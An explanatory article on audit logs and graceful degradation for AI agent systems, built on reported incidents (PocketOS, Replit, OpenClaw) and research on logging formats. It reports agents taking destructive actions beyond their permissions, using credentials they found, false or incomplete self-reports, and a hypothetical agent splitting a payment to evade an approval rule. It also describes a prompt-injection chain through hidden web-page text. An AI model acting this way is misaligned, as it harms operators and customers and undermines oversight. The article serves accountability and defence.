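# Audit logging and graceful degradation in autonomous AI agent systems

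## What audit logs and graceful degradation are for

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. Its operator needs audit logs and graceful degradation, both of which engineers have long built into other machinery. An audit log is a protected record of the agent's actions that someone who was not present can use to establish what happened and who was responsible. Graceful degradation means moving to a reduced but acceptable level of service when part of a system fails. Both are harder to build for agents than for ordinary software because no programmer wrote out the sequence of actions in advance.

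### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day. His post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes Cursor, a widely used coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

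The agent hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found an access token (a string that works like a password) in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume that held the production database. Railway kept a volume's backups on the same volume, so by Crane's account they were deleted too. All this took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, as renters arrived to collect cars, he was helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

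Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface.

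Accounts differ on the credential the agent used. Crane writes that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Although the incident was heavily publicised, a third version appeared within months. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service and deleted the backups in a separate step. Crane and Railway contradict both claims, since they both reproduce the command as a single request to Railway, made with a Railway token.

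### How an agent works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that controls how the model runs. The harness assembles an input from its standing instructions, the user's request and the results so far. The model returns text, sometimes including a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

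The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must also manage memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides this memory into the current input, a scratchpad for the current task, and a long-term store such as a database. The guide also makes the harness responsible for recording each step, so in most systems the code that carries out the actions also writes the log.

The harness also handles human approval. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, split the harness into eight components, two of which limit what an agent can do. The sandbox sets the technical limits on which files, networks and processes the agent can reach. Within those limits, the permission model sorts actions into those that run automatically, those that wait for a person's approval and those that the harness refuses. In their example, a research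 agent may search and read freely but needs its user's consent to sign in to a site or submit a form. Either limit can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent in a sound sandbox can still destroy something inside it without permission.

Written instructions, such as PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions, are a weaker kind of limit. The model reads them but can still break them unless other code enforces them. The token was on the disk, the agent could reach Railway over the network, and Railway's interface ran the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane reasonably concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles destructive requests.

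A record that names only the model leaves out much of the system that acted, because the harness is also part of the agent and affects what it can do. Gertler and his co-authors cite one small comparison in which the same model scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another.

### Why the agent's own account will not do

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. It produced a contrite text, which he calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. A model generates an explanation from its input, as it does any other text. That input may contain an accurate list of the commands it ran, but it contains no stored motive, so the model's account of why it acted is a reconstruction. Several news reports nevertheless treated the confession as testimony.

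The text has gaps even on matters of fact. As Crane reproduces it, it doesn't mention the token or the file that held it, a detail on which later accounts differed. It also contains an admission of breaking a rule that, as quoted, forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, though the spirit of the rule may have covered it. An investigator would want the rule itself, the full input the model had when it deleted the volume, and the command with its time and credential.

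In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the earlier state would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he might have given up on if he had believed the agent.

Two studies from September 2026 suggest that these are not isolated cases. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of that is because summaries are meant to be short, and readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan,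 the more the report resembled the plan. The study does not establish how often reports were false. The researchers used a second model to judge individual claims, but it agreed with their own hand coding on only 55 of 99, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring falsehood in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the model's input, and checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. Even one distinctive line from a file counted as having looked at it, yet the agent missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 622 of those runs, about 80%, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed completeness also missed planted defects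 at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. File review is a narrow task, so the 80% figure should not be applied to refunds or emails, but the study does show that an operator who reads only the final report will sometimes approve work the agent never did.

In both studies, the log was more reliable than the model's own account because the harness recorded each call as it ran and the model did not write the entries. That separation needs protecting because, as Gertler and his co-authors point out, leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and configuration. An agent that can edit the logging code can control what gets recorded.

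### Logs, traces and accountability

The data operators already collect about their agents usually consists of traces. A trace is the step-by-step technical record of one run, which developers keep mainly for debugging. They may store only a sample of traces, delete them after a week, or leave them where any engineer can edit them. These practices matter little for finding bugs, but they can make traces unsuitable as an audit log. An audit log has to let a sceptical outsider verify, perhaps a year later, which credential the agent used and whether anyone has changed the entry since.

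Live monitoring tracks a run while there is still time to intervene. Unlike a log read afterwards, it can prevent harm, but it doesn't necessarily leave a lasting record. Nobody watching a dashboard would have caught a nine-second deletion, so a monitor meant to stop an action that fast has to intercept the tool call before it runs.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that help explain what a log is for. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor then needs to establish what happened, whether the system followed policy, and who or what was responsible. *Accountability* is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability*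 when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the behaviour and reaching the verdict. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, ranging from whether the actions can be recovered to whether the evidence is intact.

The PocketOS case shows the difference between the three. Crane spent a weekend auditing and established which command was run and which token was used, but he and Railway still disagree about whether he could have chosen a token with narrower permissions. A record of the token's creation, including the options shown on screen at the time, would do much to settle this, but neither side has published one.

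Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is close to a tautology given how they define the words. A court could make the operator pay for every loss without opening a log, but then nobody would know which part of the system to repair. Finding that part is a better reason to keep records than deciding who pays. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit, from evidence to verdict, on any deployed system.

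### Faults, failures and reduced service

The vocabulary of graceful degradation is older and comes from physical machinery. A *fault* is something wrong with a part, and a *failure* means the whole machine no longer does its job. Cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits so that a leak in one (a fault) does not leave the car unable to stop (a failure).

Many cars are also designed for *graceful degradation*. When the engine's controller detects an implausible sensor reading, it limits the engine's power, but the driver can still drive slowly to a garage.

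A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing further harm. A lift reaches one by clamping its brakes and holding the cabin in place, which leaves the passengers stuck but unhurt. An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state within easy reach, because switching everything off would endanger everyone aboard. Agents fall somewhere between the two. Stopping an agent before it has paid out any money is usually harmless, but stopping it after it makes a payment and before it records that payment may cause the next run to pay again.

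A system *fails closed* if it blocks actions when a check or a dependency is unavailable, and *fails open* if it lets them continue. The gas valve in a boiler fails closed. If the flame sensor loses its signal, a spring shuts off the gas. An electromagnetic lock on a fire exit fails open so that people can get out during a power cut. Which is safer depends on whether a wrongly blocked action or a wrongly permitted one does more damage.

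The PocketOS incident began with a minor fault, a credential mismatch in a staging environment. No enforced rule specified what the agent should do next, so the model improvised, with far more access than the task required. If the harness had responded by dropping to read-only access and notifying a developer, the mismatch would only have interrupted that developer's Friday afternoon.

A reduced mode helps only if it actually blocks the actions it prohibits. Replit responded to its incident by building a planning-only mode. Cursor already had one, Plan Mode, which it marketed as restricting agents to read-only operations until the user approves. According to Crane, an agent deleted files despite a typed order to run nothing, and in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement.

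### A refund agent, and why the two subjects meet

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and emails customers. The agent handles 10,000 runs a day and logs 40 events per run. A run with only a few tool calls can plausibly produce that many events if the log includes model calls, permission checks, tool results and retries.

| The refund agent (invented) | Figure |
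|---|---|
| Runs per day | 10,000 |
| Logged events per run | 40 |
| Logged events per day | 400,000 |
| Logged events per year | 146 million |
| Largest single refund | $200 |
| Most it could pay out in a day, at one refund per run | $2 million |

One afternoon the retailer's fraud-checking service stops responding, and the harness stops the agent from issuing refunds. For two hours the agent only looks up orders and tells customers that a person will follow up. A month later, a customer complains that the agent refused her a refund that afternoon after giving her neighbour the same refund in the morning. If the log records the two conversations but not the change of mode, an auditor may mistake the difference for arbitrary treatment or a fault in the model. The log has to record when the mode changed, what triggered the change and what the agent could still do. However, Nian and colleagues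 find that current traces rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases of a run.

Logging also depends on graceful degradation, because the log itself can fail. If its storage fills up while the fraud check still works, the agent can keep issuing refunds that nobody will be able to account for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers this case in its catalogue of security controls. Under the relevant control, reproduced on CSF Tools' *AU-5* page, an organisation chooses which logging failures trigger a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode, unless it has another way to log. The control is optional because none of the institute's baseline sets includes it. The accompanying guidance, on myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* page, accepts that a logging failure may not be severe enough to justify a full shutdown. For the retailer,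 each hour without a log means about 417 runs and up to $83,000 in refunds that nobody can trace, while each hour of full shutdown leaves about 417 customers without an answer.

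## Choosing which actions and details to record

The refund agent logs 400,000 events a day, but its log could still lack the detail needed to settle a dispute. An operator can avoid this by listing the questions an auditor will ask and recording the fields needed to answer them.

### Five questions an auditor must answer

Nian and colleagues describe an audit result as a statement with five parts: an action, its context, a verdict on whether the action broke a rule, the person or component responsible, and a guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the log, and the researchers propose two metrics for each property.

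| Question | Property of the log | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions that have any entry. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields present, among actions that have an entry |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
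| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules on which the log permits a verdict. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until an auditor could detect it from the log |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | *Attribution completeness*: share of relevant actions with an unbroken chain back to whoever started them. *Attribution chain depth*: average number of links recovered |
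| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | *Integrity strength*: a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures. *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole log |

Suppose a refund run contains five relevant actions: looking up the order, checking for fraud, requesting approval, paying, and emailing the customer. If the log has entries for four of them, action coverage is 4/5, or 80%. If each entry needs five fields, and three entries are complete but the payment entry has only two of them, record fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4)/4, or 85%. The operator needs both numbers because a log that recorded only the name of every tool called would have perfect coverage but low fidelity.

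A weakness of the metric behind the 85% is that it gives every field the same weight. If the payment entry lacks the amount and the recipient, it is useless for most refund disputes, even when average fidelity is high. Operators should therefore check the fidelity of each field for their riskiest actions.

Measuring a log's coverage requires knowing what the agent did from a source other than the log being tested. An operator can script a test run, or compare the log with an outside source such as the payment provider's statement. A related problem, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge, is that in most logs a phase that never happened looks the same as one that wasn't recorded. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help.

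By their definition, a run is auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the operator chooses, but they offer no guidance on where to set those thresholds. The other three metrics (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how burdensome the audit would be. For payments, the retailer should insist on complete coverage. At one refund per run, 99% coverage would leave 100 refunds a day, worth up to $20,000, with no log entry.

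### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

Suppose the retailer has a rule that refunds above $100 need prior approval. Nian and colleagues call this a structural policy, meaning software can check it from recorded fields without interpreting language. Checking it requires the amount, the approval, and the times of the approval and the payment. There are three possible results: the refund complied, it broke the rule, or the rule is *undecidable* from the log.

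Their proposition concerns the undecidable case. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the steps in a run whose entries could supply them. For the refund rule, *S* includes both the approval and the payment. If some field in *F* is missing from the entries for every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable for that run, because a verdict requires every field in *F* and no other entries could supply the missing one.

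Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it matters in practice because it means that logging more events does not help if they all lack the same field. If the harness never records amounts, the retailer can keep all 146 million events from a year and still have refunds it cannot check.

The proposition is slightly too strict for this rule. An auditor can tell that a $60 refund complied without seeing the approval field, and that a refund with valid prior approval complied without seeing the amount. But the auditor can't judge a large refund without the approval field or an unapproved refund without the amount, and these are the refunds most worth checking.

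An audit log needs a field that links each approval to a particular payment. Without it, if a run contains two refunds and one approval, an auditor can't tell which refund the supervisor approved, even if the log records the amounts, the approval and the time of each action.

A field that left no trace anywhere can't be recovered later, so the retailer should write out its rules before it designs the log and mark every fact that each rule depends on. This won't work for every rule. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. No single field can show whether an email broke that rule, so somebody has to read the email.

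### The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log entry with eight fields for each action an agent takes. Its prototype creates these entries by intercepting the agent's tool calls.

- *Intent* is the action the model proposed, with the tool's name and arguments. It excludes the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.
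- *Policy evaluation* lists the automatic checks that examined the proposal, their verdicts and the version of the policy in force.
- *Human approval* identifies who approved the action, when they did so and what text they saw.
- *Execution* is the exact command or request that the harness sent.
- *Effects* are the response, the error or the change in data, as opposed to the agent's description of them.
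- *Context provenance* identifies the documents and tool results the agent used, and whether it was working in development, staging or production.
- *Code provenance* identifies the versions of the agent software, the tool code and any add-on skills.
- *Delegation provenance* identifies the agent that requested the action, if there was one, and the authority it passed on.

Recording both intent and execution is useful because they can differ. Suppose the model proposes a refund of $140 and the payment service takes amounts in cents. If the harness sends 140, the customer receives $1.40. With both fields, an engineer can see that the model proposed the right amount and that the fault is in the harness.

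The text shown to the approver is also worth recording, because a supervisor who clicked "Approve refund for order 58213?" has not necessarily approved a refund of $140. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action.

Their list of code versions does not include the language model. The retailer should add it, because a provider can change the model while the retailer's code stays the same.

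Version numbers also don't show who decided to deploy a version. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was live and who approved its release, but companies often scatter that information across configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a separate trail for these decisions. The retailer needs one too, because if someone raised the approval limit from $100 to $150 in June, the policy version in a refund entry would lead an auditor to the new limit but not to the person who authorised it.

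To test whether separate fields help investigators, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, one of them relevant. A text search for the delegation behind that command returned 13, again with one relevant. Searches on the structured fields returned only the right entries. The researchers chose both the failures and the searches, and they compared structured fields with plain text logs, so a company that already has structured logging should expect a smaller benefit.

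### Blocked attempts, retries and fallbacks

Many logs contain mainly successful actions. In Nian and colleagues' example of the agent that emails customer data, the log contains the database query and the email, but not the policy check that blocked an earlier version of the email or the human approval of the reworded one. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the check.

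The refund agent could evade its approval rule in the same way. Suppose the harness blocks the agent's $140 refund for lack of approval, and the agent then issues two $70 refunds. A log of only completed actions would contain two refunds that comply with the rule. An auditor would need the record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent had split the payment and that the limit should probably apply to the total for each order.

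In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a logging format in which every entry has one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. When a policy check denies an action or escalates it to a person, the software must write the entry before the action would have run, because an entry written afterwards would not prove that the check came first. The entry has a label for its timing, but a dishonest or faulty harness could mislabel it, so Sharif recommends an independent recorder and outside timestamps for systems that need stronger evidence.

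Sharif requires a log entry before a payment by any system that EU law classes as high-risk, and expects a linked entry afterwards. This is good practice for any agent that moves money. If the harness crashes halfway through a payment, the log still contains the first entry, and the retailer knows to ask the payment provider what happened.

The log should also link each retry to the original request. When a payment request times out, the harness can't determine whether the provider paid and may send the request again. The log then contains two entries for $140, and an auditor needs to know whether they represent two refunds or two attempts at one. Sharif's format links each entry to the one before it but has no field that marks a retry, so the retailer would have to add one.

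Fallbacks, such as the refund agent's two hours without the fraud check, need their own entries. Sharif's format has a record type for changes in an agent's state, with optional fields for the old state, the new state and the trigger. The retailer could record a change from "full service" to "lookup only" with the trigger "fraud check unavailable".

### Tracing responsibility when agents delegate

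Suppose the retailer adds a chat agent that passes customers' refund requests to the refund agent. The payment entry identifies the refund agent, but the mistake may have happened earlier. Nian and colleagues describe a longer chain. One agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the final call, an investigator can identify the second agent but not the agent that set the task, and can't tell that the second agent picked the skill during the run.

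A delegation record closes this gap by showing who passed on authority, to whom, for what and until when. The Flight Recorder's version also contains a fingerprint of the matching entry in the requesting agent's log, so an investigator can move from one log to the other. When the agents belong to different organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that sets out the authority.

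For example, the chat agent might authorise a refund of up to $140 on one order for the next 15 minutes. If the refund agent pays $180, it has exceeded its authority. If the chat agent authorised $180 although the customer had asked for $140, the chat agent made the error. The payment entry is the same in both cases, so the delegation record is needed to tell which agent was at fault.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, extend the idea across companies. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Under their proposal, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each keep their own records, tagged with a shared identifier. An auditor can then compare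 what each party asked for with what the next one did, and no single company controls all the evidence.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), includes a record for each change in permissions. Its sample entries, which are only illustrations, show why the order of these changes matters. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the entry in which the user extends its permission from reading the calendar to writing to it is dated 10:02. In a real log, an auditor would want to know what authority the agent had at 10:00. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not cover a service that refuses to keep records, or collusion among all the parties.

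Full chains are still hard to capture. Nian and colleagues tested a gateway that checks tool calls before they run, and it recorded the agent making each call but not everyone upstream. Even a complete chain does not settle who is to blame, because several agents may have contributed to the result.

### A complete entry for a $140 refund

The following invented entry uses the eight Flight Recorder fields and a header that identifies the event. A customer has reported a damaged item, the harness has blocked a first attempt to refund it, and a supervisor has since approved the refund.

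| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | Run 20418, event 27, 14:32:07; full-service mode; retry of blocked event 19; written by the tool gateway; fingerprint of event 26 |
| Intent | Refund $140.00 on order 58213; reason: arrived damaged |
| Policy evaluation | Rule 7, version 3 (refunds above $100 need prior approval): allowed |
| Human approval | Supervisor 114, at 14:31:40, for event 27; text shown: "Refund $140.00 on order 58213, item damaged?" |
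| Execution | Request to payment service: 14,000 cents, order 58213, using the refund agent's production credential |
| Effects | Payment service accepted the request; refund reference 90177 |
| Context provenance | Order record 58213 and the customer's message, with a fingerprint of each; production environment |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent software, refund tool and language model |
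| Delegation provenance | Chat agent, its event 8; authority to refund up to $140 on order 58213 until 14:43 |

The gateway can write everything except the effects before it sends the payment, then add the effects in a linked entry. The next table shows the complete entry with one detail removed at a time.

| Detail removed | What an auditor can no longer establish | Question affected |
|---|---|---|
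| Payment service's response | Whether the service accepted the refund | What happened? |
| Link to blocked event 19 | Whether this was the agent's first attempt | In what context? |
| Sources the agent used | What evidence of damage the agent had | In what context? |
| Policy version | Whether the limit was $100 that day | Did it break a rule? |
| Time of approval | Whether approval came before payment | Did it break a rule? |
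| Text shown to the supervisor | Whether she knew the amount | Who was responsible? |
| Amount the model proposed | Whether the model or the harness chose the figure sent | Who was responsible? |
| Code and model versions | Which release needs fixing | Who was responsible? |
| Delegation | Which agent passed on the request, and with what limit | Who was responsible? |
| Fingerprint of event 26 | Whether someone has since altered the previous entry | Can the evidence be trusted? |

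The amount appears in several fields on purpose. If an engineer deleted it from the execution field to save space, the log would still contain the $140 that the model proposed and the supervisor approved, but nobody could check whether the harness sent the same amount.

### The formats on offer

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source project that standardises how software records traces. Its conventions divide a trace into spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include the model's name, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the type of any error. In the April 2026 text, the messages sent to and from the model are "Opt-In", so software does not capture them by default. The conventions warn that these messages are likely to contain personal data. The messages also contain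 the arguments of the tool calls the model requests, so by default the record of the model call would omit the $140.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, version and conversation, but no field for a policy verdict or a human approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, concludes that compliance staff looking for evidence of human oversight would find no matching type of event. This gap is reasonable in a debugging tool, but an operator who relies on these conventions for an audit log will have to fill it. Both sets of conventions have the status "Development", so they may still change.

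Two proposals from 2026 directly address auditing. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif's is the more detailed and has a fixed list of required fields. To protect privacy, it stores a tool's arguments only as a hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can directly read the original. An auditor who already has the full arguments can check them against the hash, but cannot read $140 from it. In Sharif's example, a transfer of £500, the amount is visible only because one record includes an optional cost estimate. A retailer that used only the required fields could not check its approval rule from the log alone. It would also need the original data, which Sharif allows operators to keep in a separate store.

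| | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | In message content, off by default | Hash only | Not in the sample action record |
| Human approval | No field | Optional field for human intervention | Interaction and permission-change records |
| Blocked action | No policy field | "Denied" outcome, with optional reasons | No separate record type |
| Delegation | Records that one agent invoked another, but not its authority | Recipient, hash of the task, optional limits | Both parties, scope and expiry |
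| Status | In development | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |

Anyone can submit an individual Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted standard and expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's page lists the March version of Sharif's draft as an individual document with no publication stream, and the draft's "Standards Track" label expresses only what Sharif intends. The file names of drafts that a working group has adopted normally begin with "draft-ietf", but these two begin with "draft-sharif" and "draft-kuehlewind".

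In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group that would define common audit records and a way to pass identifiers between services (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz posted a revised draft of their proposal in September and are continuing without a working group.

The retailer would need to add to any of these formats to check every rule. It can keep OpenTelemetry for debugging and write a separate audit entry for each consequential action, with the approval, policy verdict and amount in readable fields. If it borrows names from the drafts, it should record which version it used, since Sharif added a required field between March and August.

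## Recording what the agent read, remembered and reasoned

The complete refund entry above shows what the agent did, who approved it and which documents it used, but it may not show why the model chose that action. The cause can be many steps earlier, in a web page the agent read, a memory it saved last week or an instruction that dropped out of its input.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting them anyway and continued after she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". On his blog, Simon Willison quotes her explanation that her inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a run approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older text with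 a summary, and Yue says her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

A leftover "be proactive" instruction could also have caused the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. A list of tool calls would contain the same deletions in either case, so she would need the summary and a copy of the files the harness loaded to tell the two causes apart.

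### Eight transfers between four stores

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four stores:

- The *working context* is the model's current input, together with the KV cache, which holds intermediate calculations that the server running the model keeps for reuse.
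- *Session history* is the full transcript of a run, which the harness keeps outside the model's input.
- *Persistent memory* carries over from one run to the next.
- The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. For the retailer, it includes order records and the payment service.

Eight kinds of transfer move information between these stores or between agents. A transfer can bring in unchecked content, lose content during rewriting, or restore only part of an earlier state.

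| Transfer | What happens | Typical failure | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | Text on a web page acts as an instruction | Source, trust label and fingerprint of each piece of text |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | An irrelevant or conflicting memory enters | Fingerprints of everything loaded; which control enforces each rule |
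| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | The summary omits a user's instruction | Instructions and identifiers kept or dropped; link to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later runs | It saves a false or planted claim | Source, trust label, writer and result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | A claim loses its source, or an outdated fact survives | Source entries, trust label and entries replaced |
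| Action | The agent changes the environment | It does something nobody authorised | Arguments, origin of the inputs, approval and number of times used |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | One store keeps what the others have discarded | Matching identifiers for every restored store and the server's cache |
| Delegation | Another agent receives a task | An error or excessive authority passes on | Task, inputs, powers granted and result returned |

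Studies have found several of these failures to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, which found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who found that in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. In a refund agent's memory, "the customer says she has a lifetime guarantee" might become "the customer has a lifetime guarantee". Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

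The harness has to attach these labels itself. If it relies on a source description inside the text, an attacker can write a false one. In a study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem.

### A chain of five failures

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate their records with a five-step chain, which the refund agent could reproduce. Suppose a supervisor has told the agent not to rely on sellers' own web pages when deciding refunds.

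1. The agent opens a seller's product page, which contains hidden text claiming that all refunds on the item are pre-approved. The observation record holds the page's address and fingerprint, and labels the text untrusted.
2. The page is so long that the harness compacts the context, and the summary omits the supervisor's instruction. The compaction record lists that instruction as dropped.
3. The agent saves the claim about pre-approval to memory. The memory record links it to the page and keeps the untrusted label.
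4. The next day, another run loads the memory and refunds $90 on an item that the retailer sells as non-refundable. The context-assembly record includes the memory, and the action record links the payment to it.
5. The harness restores the agent's files to their state before the mistake, but the server keeps calculations from the abandoned steps. The rollback record identifies the restored files but no fresh cache.

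A log of tool calls would contain an ordinary $90 payment, below the limit for prior approval. With the transfer records, an auditor can trace the payment back to the memory and then to the page. This works only if the retailer keeps the transcript of the first run for as long as it keeps the memory.

The leftover calculations in step 5 can change what the model does next, even though the discarded text is no longer in its input. Zhang and Yang, whom Shah and Kathrotia cite, found that these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and that rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The problem arises only if the server keeps a session's state after the harness abandons part of that session. Some commercial providers hide their cache from customers, and the log should then note that nobody could check it.

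Researchers have demonstrated some of the steps in this sequence. For example, Zou and colleagues showed that a web agent could save instructions from one manipulated product page and later recall them on other sites. But Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that no single benchmark yet covers the whole sequence.

### Testing the transfer records

Shah and Kathrotia built software that records all eight transfers and tested it on 240 controlled runs. Half of the runs were clean, and the rest contained planted faults of six types, with 20 runs per type: injected instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in compaction, memories that lost their limits, reused approvals, incomplete rollbacks, and violations by a second agent. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry spans and with a log of tool calls alone.

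| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans produced false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so properly approved actions looked suspicious. Adding approvals to the spans should reduce these false alarms. Most of the gain from transfer records came from simple software checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary. Those checks missed only constraints that were lost through rewording in a summary, which require a second model to catch.

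The researchers then removed groups of fields to see how many of the 120 faulty runs they could still trace. The full records led to the correct step in 118. Without the links between pieces of content, the figure fell to 58. Without approvals and cache identifiers it was 78, and without the lists of what each rewrite had changed it was 100.

Those three losses are 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to exactly 118, so each planted fault probably depended on only one group of fields. That is unsurprising, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records. Real failures often have several causes, including some that nobody thought to record. The 98.3% is therefore best read as confirmation that the software captures what its designers intended, and they say it still needs testing on live systems.

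There is better evidence that ordinary logs are inadequate. On Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

### How compaction loses a user's instructions

Most refund runs are short enough to fit in the context window. An agent that worked through a queue of complaints all day would need to compact its context repeatedly, and each summary could omit an instruction.

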